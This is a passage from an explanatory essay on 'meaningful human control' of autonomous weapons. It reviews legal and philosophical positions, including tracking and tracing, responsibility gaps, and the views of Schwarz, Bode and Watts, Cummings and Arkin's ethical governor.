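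A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rushed revision could lead to strikes on friendly troops and civilians. He warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded weapons into such strikes so that allies would close their bases to American forces. Horowitz was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

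The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Meanwhile, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to start operating by October 2027. The Pentagon had already approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows for more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg. In Ekelhof's mission, people at headquarters chose the target. If software takes over more of that work, a pilot who relies on headquarters will rely on less human judgement than before.

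### Whether existing law is enough

Supporters of distributed control often add that states need no new treaty. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made an influential version of this case in their 2013 article "Out of the Loop". A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or if it causes unnecessary suffering. Autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful in either way, and the legal review that states must carry out on new weapons should catch any that are. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern each use of every other weapon. If commanders cannot tell whether using a weapon in a certain town would comply with those rules, the law already forbids them to use it there.

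On this argument, a separate rule on human control would either repeat the law or prohibit lawful strikes, some of which might be better for civilians than the alternatives. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 paper in which the US government argues that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. Eric Talbot Jensen, another legal scholar, denies that the law of armed conflict requires any human judgement. Russia has long maintained in Geneva that existing law is adequate, and the United States does not support a ban.

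Ekelhof worries, more cautiously, that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. If "meaningful human control" required a pilot to see the target, much bombing that states now regard as lawful would fail the test. States might then stretch the term until it covered everything they already do.

The argument is right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but the law leaves open some of the most important points. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, so it is unsettled by what point the user must have judged the facts. They also disagree about how much foresight is enough. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds three different policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. Even if existing law is sufficient as a set of principles, a commander may not be able to determine from it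 whether a two-hour search is too long.

The answer also affects companies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. A vendor that accepts "any lawful use" lets the military decide whatever the law leaves unsettled.

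### Old information and shared responsibility

People who make decisions early in the chain can use only what they know at the time. Planners can establish that a compound houses soldiers, but they can't know that a bus will stop outside at the moment of impact. Ekelhof's pilot, flying above the cloud, would not see the bus. Ordinary bombing carries this risk too, but its planners at least know where to look for changes. Someone who sends a weapon to search an area has to anticipate every place in it where the weapon might strike.

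Errors made early in the chain can also carry through to later decisions. At the start of its war with Iran, the United States mistakenly hit a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS. Although this does not show that an autonomous weapon was at fault, it does show the danger of a chain in which each person relies on the previous one's information. Adding more people to the chain provides little extra protection if they all work from the same outdated data.

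Sharing control can also leave nobody exercising it. The pilot assumes that staff at headquarters have checked the target, they assume that the intelligence is current, and the analysts assume that someone will look again before the strike. Blame is then hard to assign, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on "the human operator and the chain of command", which could include a dozen people.

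Armies partly address this by giving a particular commander the authority to approve a strike and, in Ekelhof's account, by giving it to a more senior one when civilians are at greater risk. That works if the commander knows what the earlier steps left unchecked and can stop the attack. It works less well for choices built into the software, since the commander may not know, for example, that a contractor labelled a civilian lorry as military. The three officials who approve an American weapon are easy to identify, but they do not approve individual strikes.

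### When limits are enough

Supporters reply that commanders don't need to foresee everything if they restrict what the weapon can do. They can limit how long it operates, where it goes, what it attacks and how many times it strikes. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings guides the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, and those limits make its behaviour easier to predict.

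The longer a weapon searches, the more likely it is to encounter a civilian truck that fits its target profile. Suppose such trucks enter the search area at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If one arrives every ten hours on average, the chance is about 2 per cent in fifteen minutes, 18 per cent in two hours and 59 per cent in nine hours, the time the Harpy NG can circle. Halving the search area would cut the rate, by roughly half if traffic is evenly spread.

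A narrower target profile reduces the number of civilian objects that the weapon could mistake for a target. A cap on the number of strikes doesn't prevent a mistaken first strike, but it limits how many times the weapon can repeat the mistake.

All this assumes that the commander knows the rate and that it stays the same, but traffic in war often changes. If shelling starts in the next town, fifty civilian trucks may come down the road within an hour, and last week's count will be useless. The weapon also has to stay within its limits. An enemy may lead it outside its area with false GPS signals, or jam the data link and block its requests for an operator's help, so it must be able to stop by itself.

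Limits therefore work best where civilians rarely appear, the target is hard to confuse with anything else, and the scene changes little while the weapon is active. A twenty-minute search for warships in a stretch of sea that civilian vessels avoid could meet all three requirements. A two-hour search for trucks near a town that people are fleeing meets none of them. The officer by the river could make that search safer by posting an observer on the road who could call it off, but then a person would again be judging the scene shortly before the strike.

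## The view that control means responsiveness to human reasons

In the search by the river, an observer on the road can make the weapon behave differently if a bus full of children turns up, which a time limit cannot do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a weapon is under meaningful human control only if it is responsive in this way, so that its behaviour would change with people's moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. They add that someone must understand the weapon and their own responsibility for what it does. Neither condition specifies how close that person must be to the strike, so the account does not settle the dispute between people who want a judgement on each attack and people who look to the whole chain of command.

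### Guidance control

The account adapts a theory of human responsibility. Philosophers have long argued over whether anyone can be responsible for an action that earlier causes fully explain. Compatibilists think so, and in 1998 the compatibilists John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that responsibility requires "guidance control". In one of their examples, a learner driver turns right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go anywhere else, the instructor would have taken over and turned right anyway. She couldn't have made the car go elsewhere, but she still guided it through the turn herself.

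Guidance control has two parts. The process that leads to the action, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons. It must recognise strong reasons in a wide range of circumstances and be able to act on them. An agoraphobic person's mechanism isn't responsive enough if they see someone in the street who needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but can't.

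The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly blame or praise them for the effects. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but through a mechanism that someone else implanted. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

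Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include machines. If a commander acts through sensors, software and a munition, the process that leads to the strike includes all of these as well as the people involved. Fischer and Ravizza's first condition becomes *tracking*, and their second becomes *tracing*. The extension creates a problem because both conditions originally concern a single person. In an army, the process that responds to reasons may run through several units and companies, and perhaps nobody regards the whole of it as their own.

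### A radar beside a school

Tracking requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the Wimbledon title, switches off and concludes that he has won this year's final. Rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final, but Federer later wins this year's too. The viewer's belief is true but isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts in situations that might have occurred as well as in the one that did.

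On this view, a military system must track relevant facts, such as whether there are children at a target. It tracks this fact if it would register children when they were there and not otherwise. It must also track the moral reasons of the people using it, so that a change in those reasons would change what it does.

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars in a valley. The commander has a reason to destroy the radars, but a stronger reason not to kill a class of schoolchildren in the process. The munition homes in on radar signals. It finds a radar on an empty ridge and destroys it, as the commander wanted. If the radar had stood beside a school, the signal would have been the same and the munition would still have struck. The munition therefore failed to track the commander's reasons even on the ridge, where it got the right result in the same way as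 the television viewer.

That verdict is on the munition alone. Tracking applies to the people and devices together, so adding a map or an observer can change the result:

| Situation | What the commander's reasons call for | Munition alone | With a map of schools loaded before launch | With the map and an observer who can call off the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar on an empty ridge | Strike | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |
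| Radar beside an old school | Hold fire | Strikes | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Radar beside a hall where classes began last week | Hold fire | Strikes | Strikes | Holds fire, if the observer knows about the classes |
| Truce begins after launch | Hold fire | Strikes | Strikes | Holds fire, if the news and the abort order get through |

A system can also fail by being too cautious. A munition that held fire near every building would spare the school, but it would also spare a radar beside an empty barn, and so fail to respond to the commander's reason to attack. No sensor is perfect, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must set a reasonable threshold for how reliable the response has to be, but they don't propose one.

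What a system tracks can depend on what its users know. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than there is. It works for a crew that knows about the error but misleads a replacement crew that doesn't. The same problem could arise with a weapon when an army rotates its crew.

A system may also rely on the wrong feature for a long time before anyone notices. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. The researchers had chosen the photographs to produce this fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a less reliable military example. They write that a British Goalkeeper gun mistook an incoming Exocet missile for a friendly one in the Falklands War, but the Royal Navy acquired Goalkeeper only after that war.

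The responsiveness that tracking requires can come from the people in the system or from the way engineers have built it, so the munition does not have to understand why children matter. But the responsiveness must be demonstrable and verifiable, "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" lie in between.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can know what it will do. If the machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, neither may be able to predict its behaviour. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, even though the machine may have caused a harm for which someone ought to answer.

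In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied the problem of who is responsible for a machine's actions to autonomous weapons. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee everything it would learn. The commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

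Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose tracing as a way to close the gap. Their everyday example is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash. We still hold the driver responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be responsible instead. For a weapon, tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses it to understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

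At least one person must meet both requirements. Suppose the radar munition's programmers know that it can't recognise a school but assume that commanders will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the strikes but believes that the software recognises schools. This leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone has acted in good faith.

Tracing is meant to prevent accidents as well as to find someone to blame afterwards. Van den Hoven had earlier considered pilots whose aircraft have automatic collision avoidance. In an emergency, a pilot has only a split second to act and normally defers to the system. The pilot therefore has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. Pilots can't inspect everything themselves, so designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

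Tracing answers part of Sparrow's argument well. A commander who knows that the munition can't recognise schools, and sends it into a town anyway, is responsible for that decision without having chosen the target. Tracing answers Matthias less well. If nobody can foresee what a learning machine might do, nobody can meet the first requirement, so the machine is not under meaningful human control, and tracing closes the gap only by ruling it out.

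The phrase "in a position to understand" is also lenient, since it arguably covers a commander who received the manual but never read it. Elsewhere Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are stricter, saying that control may fail if commanders do not feel that the weapon's actions are their own. Moral responsibility also does not guarantee a conviction, because a commander who carelessly trusted the software may lack the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires.

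### Control without an operator, and an operator without control

The two conditions imply that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is operating it. Mark Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even if no human takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control something from a distance and through machines, but they doubt that the procedures are enough, because commanders may be unable to do what the procedures require.

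They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. This includes its accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that place, the supervision it needs, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well its operators are trained. A general who merely signs a form saying all this is in order does not satisfy tracing.

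People can also improve tracking without changing the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The limits on time and area that supporters of distributed control favour can work in the same way, by keeping a weapon away from situations where its commander would want it to hold fire. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics such as Noel Sharkey that the weapons of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

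The reverse case is a person who sits at the controls without having meaningful control. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the driver. The company said in its defence that he had ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, point out that the car would have responded if he had braked, so he had control in the ordinary engineering sense. But the car did not respond to his intention to arrive safely. It failed to recognise the lorry, and it had no system that could detect that he was unable to intervene and slow the car to a stop.

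An officer who can abort a strike may be in the same position. The abort button works, but the officer's reason for sparing a school has no effect if the screen doesn't show the school. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more control, and that better automation may sometimes increase it. On this view, software that reliably detected schools and cancelled the strike could give the commander more control than an officer watching a blurred video. But the software would have to be reliable, and an officer may still notice things that its designers never thought of.

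### Near and distant reasons

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio generalise from the Tesla by placing reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are simple and usually close in time to what the system does, such as an intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and usually earlier, such as a plan to get home safely or, further along the scale, the laws and values of a society. The scale draws on a traffic psychology model that divides driving into strategy, manoeuvres and operation of the controls, and on philosophical work about how intentions fit into plans.

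How near a reason is to an action depends only on its place in the order of reasons. A driver on Earth who steers a rover on Mars may have to wait about 14 minutes for it to respond, but the driver's intention to avoid a crater is still the nearest reason for the rover's movement.

For the radar munition, the most distant reasons would be the legal protection of civilians and the government's aims in the war. The rules of engagement and the commander's plan to open the valley to friendly aircraft come next. The operator's intention to hit this radar now is the nearest reason. The scale also helps to identify who might be in control, since legislators, commanders and operators typically supply different reasons, and a weapon may respond perfectly to the operator's reasons but not at all to the legislature's.

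Reasons can conflict, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch a rule under which a car follows the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one of their examples, John is driving home late, passes a wreck and wants to keep going. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls for help, because its designers have given priority to the legal duty to rescue. John has lost control of his car, but society's control over it has increased.

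A weapon built on this rule would refuse an operator's unlawful order, which sounds attractive, but it might also override an operator's decision to show mercy. An operator who sees an enemy soldier washing in a stream may want to spare him, although the law doesn't require it and the commander's plan calls for an attack. Here the operator's reason, the nearer one, seems better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as an example and accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a system should follow. The scale can't settle that disagreement because it shows only whose reasons are having an effect.

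Calvert's (2025) review of the field, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, shows that most later work on the scale concerns cars. Calvert finds it striking that the framework for weapons in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* includes only the operator. That framework therefore leaves out most of the people on the scale.

### Four properties to design for

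An engineer can't build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly from the definition, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that designers could work towards. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties apply equally well to the radar munition.

The first is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Engineers already specify the conditions in which a machine can work, such as weather and types of road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to also specify the conditions in which it ought to work, and to keep it within them. The munition may be able to find radars in a town, for example, but its users may have good reason to keep it out of towns.

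The second property is that people and machines have *compatible representations* of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. Their representations are incompatible if, for example, the commander takes "radar" to mean a military vehicle standing alone in a field, while the software classifies anything that transmits on certain frequencies as radar.

The third concerns *ability, authority and responsibility*. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A manager who approves a program's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates has authority but little ability, as does an officer who has only four seconds to use a veto. Blaming that officer if something goes wrong would make them a scapegoat.

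The fourth is an *explicit link* between what the machine does and what people decided. People who make a morally important decision, including those who label the munition's training data, should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After a strike, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it, which requires good records. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may go beyond the original tracing condition.

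The first property is the most difficult. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that moral boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about them, and that people must therefore decide when to depart from them. The third property is the most useful for weapons, because one can compare an officer's duties with the time and information the officer has. Researchers have begun to measure properties like these for cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' behaviour with their own reports of control, and *CARE-Drive* (2026) describes a way to test whether a driving model's decisions respond to stated human reasons.

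### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that whose reasons a system should track depends on the system, the chain of command and the circumstances, so nobody can settle it in advance. This leaves open whose reasons count when people disagree. A commander may want a radar destroyed by noon while the legal adviser wants another look at the site. An army could also decide after the fact that the relevant reasons were the ones the weapon happened to follow.

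The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who also worked on the four properties, found an ambiguity in the word "reasons". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes up his argument. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts for or against the action. Suppose an officer orders a strike on a truck because he believes it carries shells, when it carries children. The belief is the officer's motivating reason, but the children are a normative reason not to strike, even though he doesn't know about them. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. This seems right, since a weapon that acts on an officer's mistake is hardly under good control.

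But his reading creates another problem, because the children's presence is arguably a reason for anyone to hold fire. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral, and on many consequentialist theories all moral reasons are like this. If a weapon responds to a reason that everyone shares, we cannot tell from its response who controls it or who is responsible for it.

Baum and colleagues reply that reasons attach to people through their roles. They discuss AI agents, such as one that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. The leader has a duty to make time for students because she is their supervisor, even if that duty ultimately rests on values everyone shares. The reply suits armies, which define roles carefully. But the commander, the legal adviser and the weapon's designers all have some duty to protect schoolchildren, so roles narrow down who is responsible but don't always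 identify one person. It would be simpler to use tracking only to establish whether the weapon responds to the right reasons, and to use tracing to determine who is responsible.

### A weapon that serves a bad commander

Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers and uses it in a town anyway, to gain a military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands the weapon and knows they are likely to be blamed for using it. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use, and state that it offers no safeguard against evil controllers.

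This is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's requirement that a system respond to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*. If those are normative reasons, as Veluwenkamp argues, the weapon fails the tracking condition, because the presence of civilians was a decisive reason against the attack and had no effect on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach their conclusion by counting the commander's own bad reasons as the relevant ones.

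On this view, a weapon that carries out a commander's order for a criminal attack is under meaningful human control. There are practical reasons to accept this. A commander on trial for the attack should not be able to argue that the weapon was outside human control, and the law already forbids the attack. But accepting it weakens the claim that meaningful human control protects civilians. A state could satisfy the requirement with a weapon that carries out criminal orders perfectly, and civilians would still depend on the law and on commanders who obey it.

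### What control is for

Critics also complain that the phrase "meaningful human control" has too many meanings. "Meaningful" might describe the control or the person, who must have the right training and abilities. The "human" could be a designer, an operator, a legislator or even someone the system affects. That person could control the training data, a single strike or the decision to have the weapon at all. Two governments can promise meaningful human control while one means a trained operator and the other means a law passed years earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition removes some of this ambiguity, but only for people who adopt it.

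Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher who works on military AI, argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (2025) that people can exert control in various ways and that useful policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. One way to build it is to start with the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to reduce mistakes, an army should put people wherever trials show that they help most, and remove them where they make things worse. If the purpose is to have someone who answers for a strike, a clearly designated commander who understands the weapon may be enough, even if that person acts hours earlier. Control that exists mainly to reassure the public might need only to look convincing, so it is worth asking governments what they want control for.

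Tracking mainly serves the first aim, and tracing mainly serves the second. Neither addresses the argument from dignity. A munition could respond correctly to every fact about a group of soldiers, and its commander could accept full responsibility, without anyone having thought about the soldiers as individuals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would still regard this as meaningful human control.

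## Doubts that human control is possible or the right aim

The views described so far disagree about where human judgement belongs, but all assume that people can exercise it well under the right arrangements. Some critics doubt that an operator can, and they draw different conclusions. The political theorist Elke Schwarz fears that machines displace moral judgement. The engineer Mary Cummings would rather certify weapons than rely on people to correct them in flight, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin hopes that machines will one day obey the law better than soldiers do.

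### How a machine shapes its operator

Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that technology changes what its users notice and expect, so the usual view of a weapon as a tool that does what its user wants is wrong for weapons with AI. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog, she gives the example of the smartphone, which draws people's attention in ways that a landline never did.

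Her military examples include ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to help the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they could by hand. An Army engineer compared it to "an extra soldier in the tank". The software gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" without determining whether any of them are hostile. The crew still chooses, but in a hurry and from a list that omits anything the software failed to recognise.

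Schwarz accepts Noel Sharkey's point that people fall back on quick, automatic reasoning when they work with computers. She adds an observation from Lucy Suchman, who studies how people interact with machines. We can't observe one another's thoughts, so we infer intentions from behaviour, and we do the same with machines. If a machine's output looks sensible, its users assume it has good reasons and come to treat it as the expert.

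Operators also lack the knowledge to challenge the system. If a commander's orders seem to fall unfairly on people with dark skin, a subordinate who knows the commander's background and prejudices can judge whether to object. Schwarz cites studies showing that self-driving vehicle software is worse at recognising pedestrians with darker skin, and an operator could not see a bias like that on a screen. Training and experience might help, but frequent software updates can make an operator's understanding out of date.

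People may also have too little time to exercise control, since some ships' guns finish an engagement within seconds. Schwarz thinks slower systems can rush people too, because software that predicts events and recommends actions creates a sense of urgency.

Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, Schwarz starts from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control, but she applies it differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the mechanism behind a strike to include machines, so software that reliably spares schools can add to human control. Schwarz requires the decision to be the operator's own, made with adequate knowledge and without undue influence. Good software doesn't meet that requirement, and it may make it harder to meet if officers who mostly approve recommendations lose the ability to make moral judgements.

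She therefore doubts that people can have morally meaningful control over such weapons. She still supports the term as a legal concept because it can protect a minimum of human involvement. Neither piece argues for a ban.

A defender of human control can accept most of Schwarz's psychological claims and treat the problems she describes as faults to fix. Sharkey would give the officer more time and independent information. Devitt (2023) points out that autonomous systems may be useful in slow operations as well as fast ones, so not every use is rushed. Commanders have also always depended on maps, reports and staff officers that shape what they see. Schwarz has to show that AI makes this worse, and her evidence is uneven. She relies on a master's thesis for the claim that military personnel attribute minds to autonomous weapons. Her point about software updates is harder to answer, since an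 army can't simply stop updating its weapons.

Researchers could test part of Schwarz's argument by giving officers the same wrong recommendation, telling half that it came from software and half that it came from a colleague, and giving them all ample time and other sources to check it. If officers accepted it much more often when they thought it came from software, that would strongly support her argument. If most officers in both groups caught the error, the problem would seem to lie in rushed procedures. To find out whether officers lose moral skill, researchers would have to follow them for years.

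### A standard that slipped

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that armed forces have already let control decline. Their study, published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, catalogues 28 air defence systems and looks closely at four that shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They call human control over such systems "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators can't deliberate, because the machines are too fast and the tasks too complex. Second, control has come to mean less over the decades, as militaries have automated more functions and left the operator to supervise.

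Bode and Watts argue more broadly that this practice has created an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate. Armies relied on a few seconds of supervision for decades and came to see it as normal, without any government announcing that it was enough. Article 36 warned in 2013 that control might weaken gradually, and Bode and Watts think it has. In their view, when diplomats in Geneva try to agree on a demanding standard, their own armed forces may already have undercut it.

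Bode and Watts want a treaty that makes meaningful human control a positive obligation and sets three conditions for specific targeting decisions. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions rather than over-trust them. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts consider control at the point of use decisive, so they disagree with people who would let earlier design and testing make up for a weak operator. Read strictly, their conditions would bar some anti-missile guns from firing automatically.

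One can accept weak supervision of an anti-missile gun without accepting it elsewhere, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do. The four detailed cases are all failures, so they show how control breaks down but not how often. The claim about a norm would be stronger if militaries gave the operators of other weapons a similarly small role and cited air defence as a precedent, and weaker if they kept firmer control of those weapons. Loitering munitions are an obvious test case. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, people usually still approve their strikes, but the munitions appear capable of using force without that approval.

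### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control "illusory" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article in the magazine Technology and Society. She uses two accidents to explain why.

In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on a nearby radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999, an American bomb meant for a Yugoslav warehouse hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, about 500 yards away, and killed three journalists. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates.

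The F-15 pilots had the kind of control that many campaigners want, but they had to identify a moving target under pressure. Even an attentive person takes about half a second to notice a problem and react, and research on soldiers and pilots has found that they overlook evidence when rushed. The decision that mattered at Belgrade came long before the bomb fell. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions.

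Cummings would have people certify both the target and the weapon. A senior decision maker would certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. The manufacturer and the military service that buys the weapon would certify, to international standards that did not yet exist, that the weapon can find and identify such a target. A weapon that attacks moving or unexpected targets would have to be significantly better than people in similar circumstances at identifying targets, responding to surprises and obeying the rules of engagement. It would also need strong protection against hacking. Cummings would end the indemnity that shields American manufacturers when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield. She does not propose a licence for operators or name an independent body to check what the manufacturer and the buyer certify.

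In her view, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019, she thought that weapons relying on machine learning to recognise moving targets fell far short of it, so people had to keep that job for the time being. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) wants to keep generative AI from controlling any weapon until engineers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, she adds that developers who test only in simulation could miss catastrophic faults, and calls for physical test ranges and shared evaluation methods.

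Other writers share parts of her position. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better safeguards. Deveraux (2026) proposes a framework for the American military that combines certification with authority, restrictions and accountability. The Pentagon's operational test office might do some of the checking. The Arms Control Association reports that a Senate committee wants the office to make sure such systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

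The strongest objection to Cummings concerns targets that nobody knew about beforehand, for which Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call control at the planning stage "largely unhelpful". A certificate can cover a model of weapon and a type of target, but not the particular truck that drives into the search area during a mission. The embassy bombing also gives her argument weak support, because the mistake was in approving the target. A Tomahawk given the same coordinates would have hit the embassy just as precisely. Cummings replies that accountability is at least clear when the mistake happens at that level, but this would not have prevented the journalists' deaths.

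She also imagines a future missile that, in its last seconds of flight, detects a child and steers towards a less harmful spot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could describe that missile as *more* responsive to human reasons, and so under better control, which means the disagreement is partly about what to call control.

Her proposal would gain support if certified weapons made about as many mistakes in war as their tests had predicted, and fewer than people did in similar conditions. It would lose support if enemies and unfamiliar surroundings regularly caused failures that the tests had missed. Militaries should also record how often an operator's last-minute abort saves civilians, because those civilians could die if militaries relied on the certificate alone.

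### Soldiers who break the law

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from how badly people behave in war. He cites a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians.

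A machine has no anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure. Arkin expects that machines will also have better sensors and combine information from more sources than a soldier could. They need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the habit of making new information fit what one already believes. Machines that fight alongside soldiers could also report crimes the soldiers commit. Arkin does not expect machines to behave perfectly, but if they behave better than soldiers, fewer civilians will die, and he thinks that is worth pursuing.

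The survey is good evidence that soldiers do wrong, but not that autonomous weapons would do better. A loitering munition does not replace a soldier who kicks a civilian during a house search. Arkin also notes that people's reasons for killing civilians, such as revenge, punishment and strategic advantage, are alien to AI. But commanders and governments can have those reasons too, and a machine built to follow orders might carry out one that some soldiers would refuse. To show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, Arkin cites Second World War interviews, which historians have since disputed, in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions during an engagement. If the figure is right, the men's reluctance to fire also spared lives.

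### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech designed software to make a weapon follow the law. It named the software the "ethical governor" after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the program that proposes an attack and the machinery that carries it out:

1. Before the mission, people authorise the use of force, accept responsibility for it and set the rules. Prohibitions from the law of war go into a permanent store, which can be changed only with two people's permission. Rules for the particular mission go into a temporary one.
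2. When the weapon proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings and other data into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". The identification of the target must also reach a level of certainty that people set beforehand.
3. The governor checks the prohibitions. If any of them applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
4. It then looks for a rule that positively requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, it blocks the attack.
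5. Finally, it estimates the harm. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage. A table sets how much damage is acceptable for a target of that importance. If the damage is too high, the governor tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

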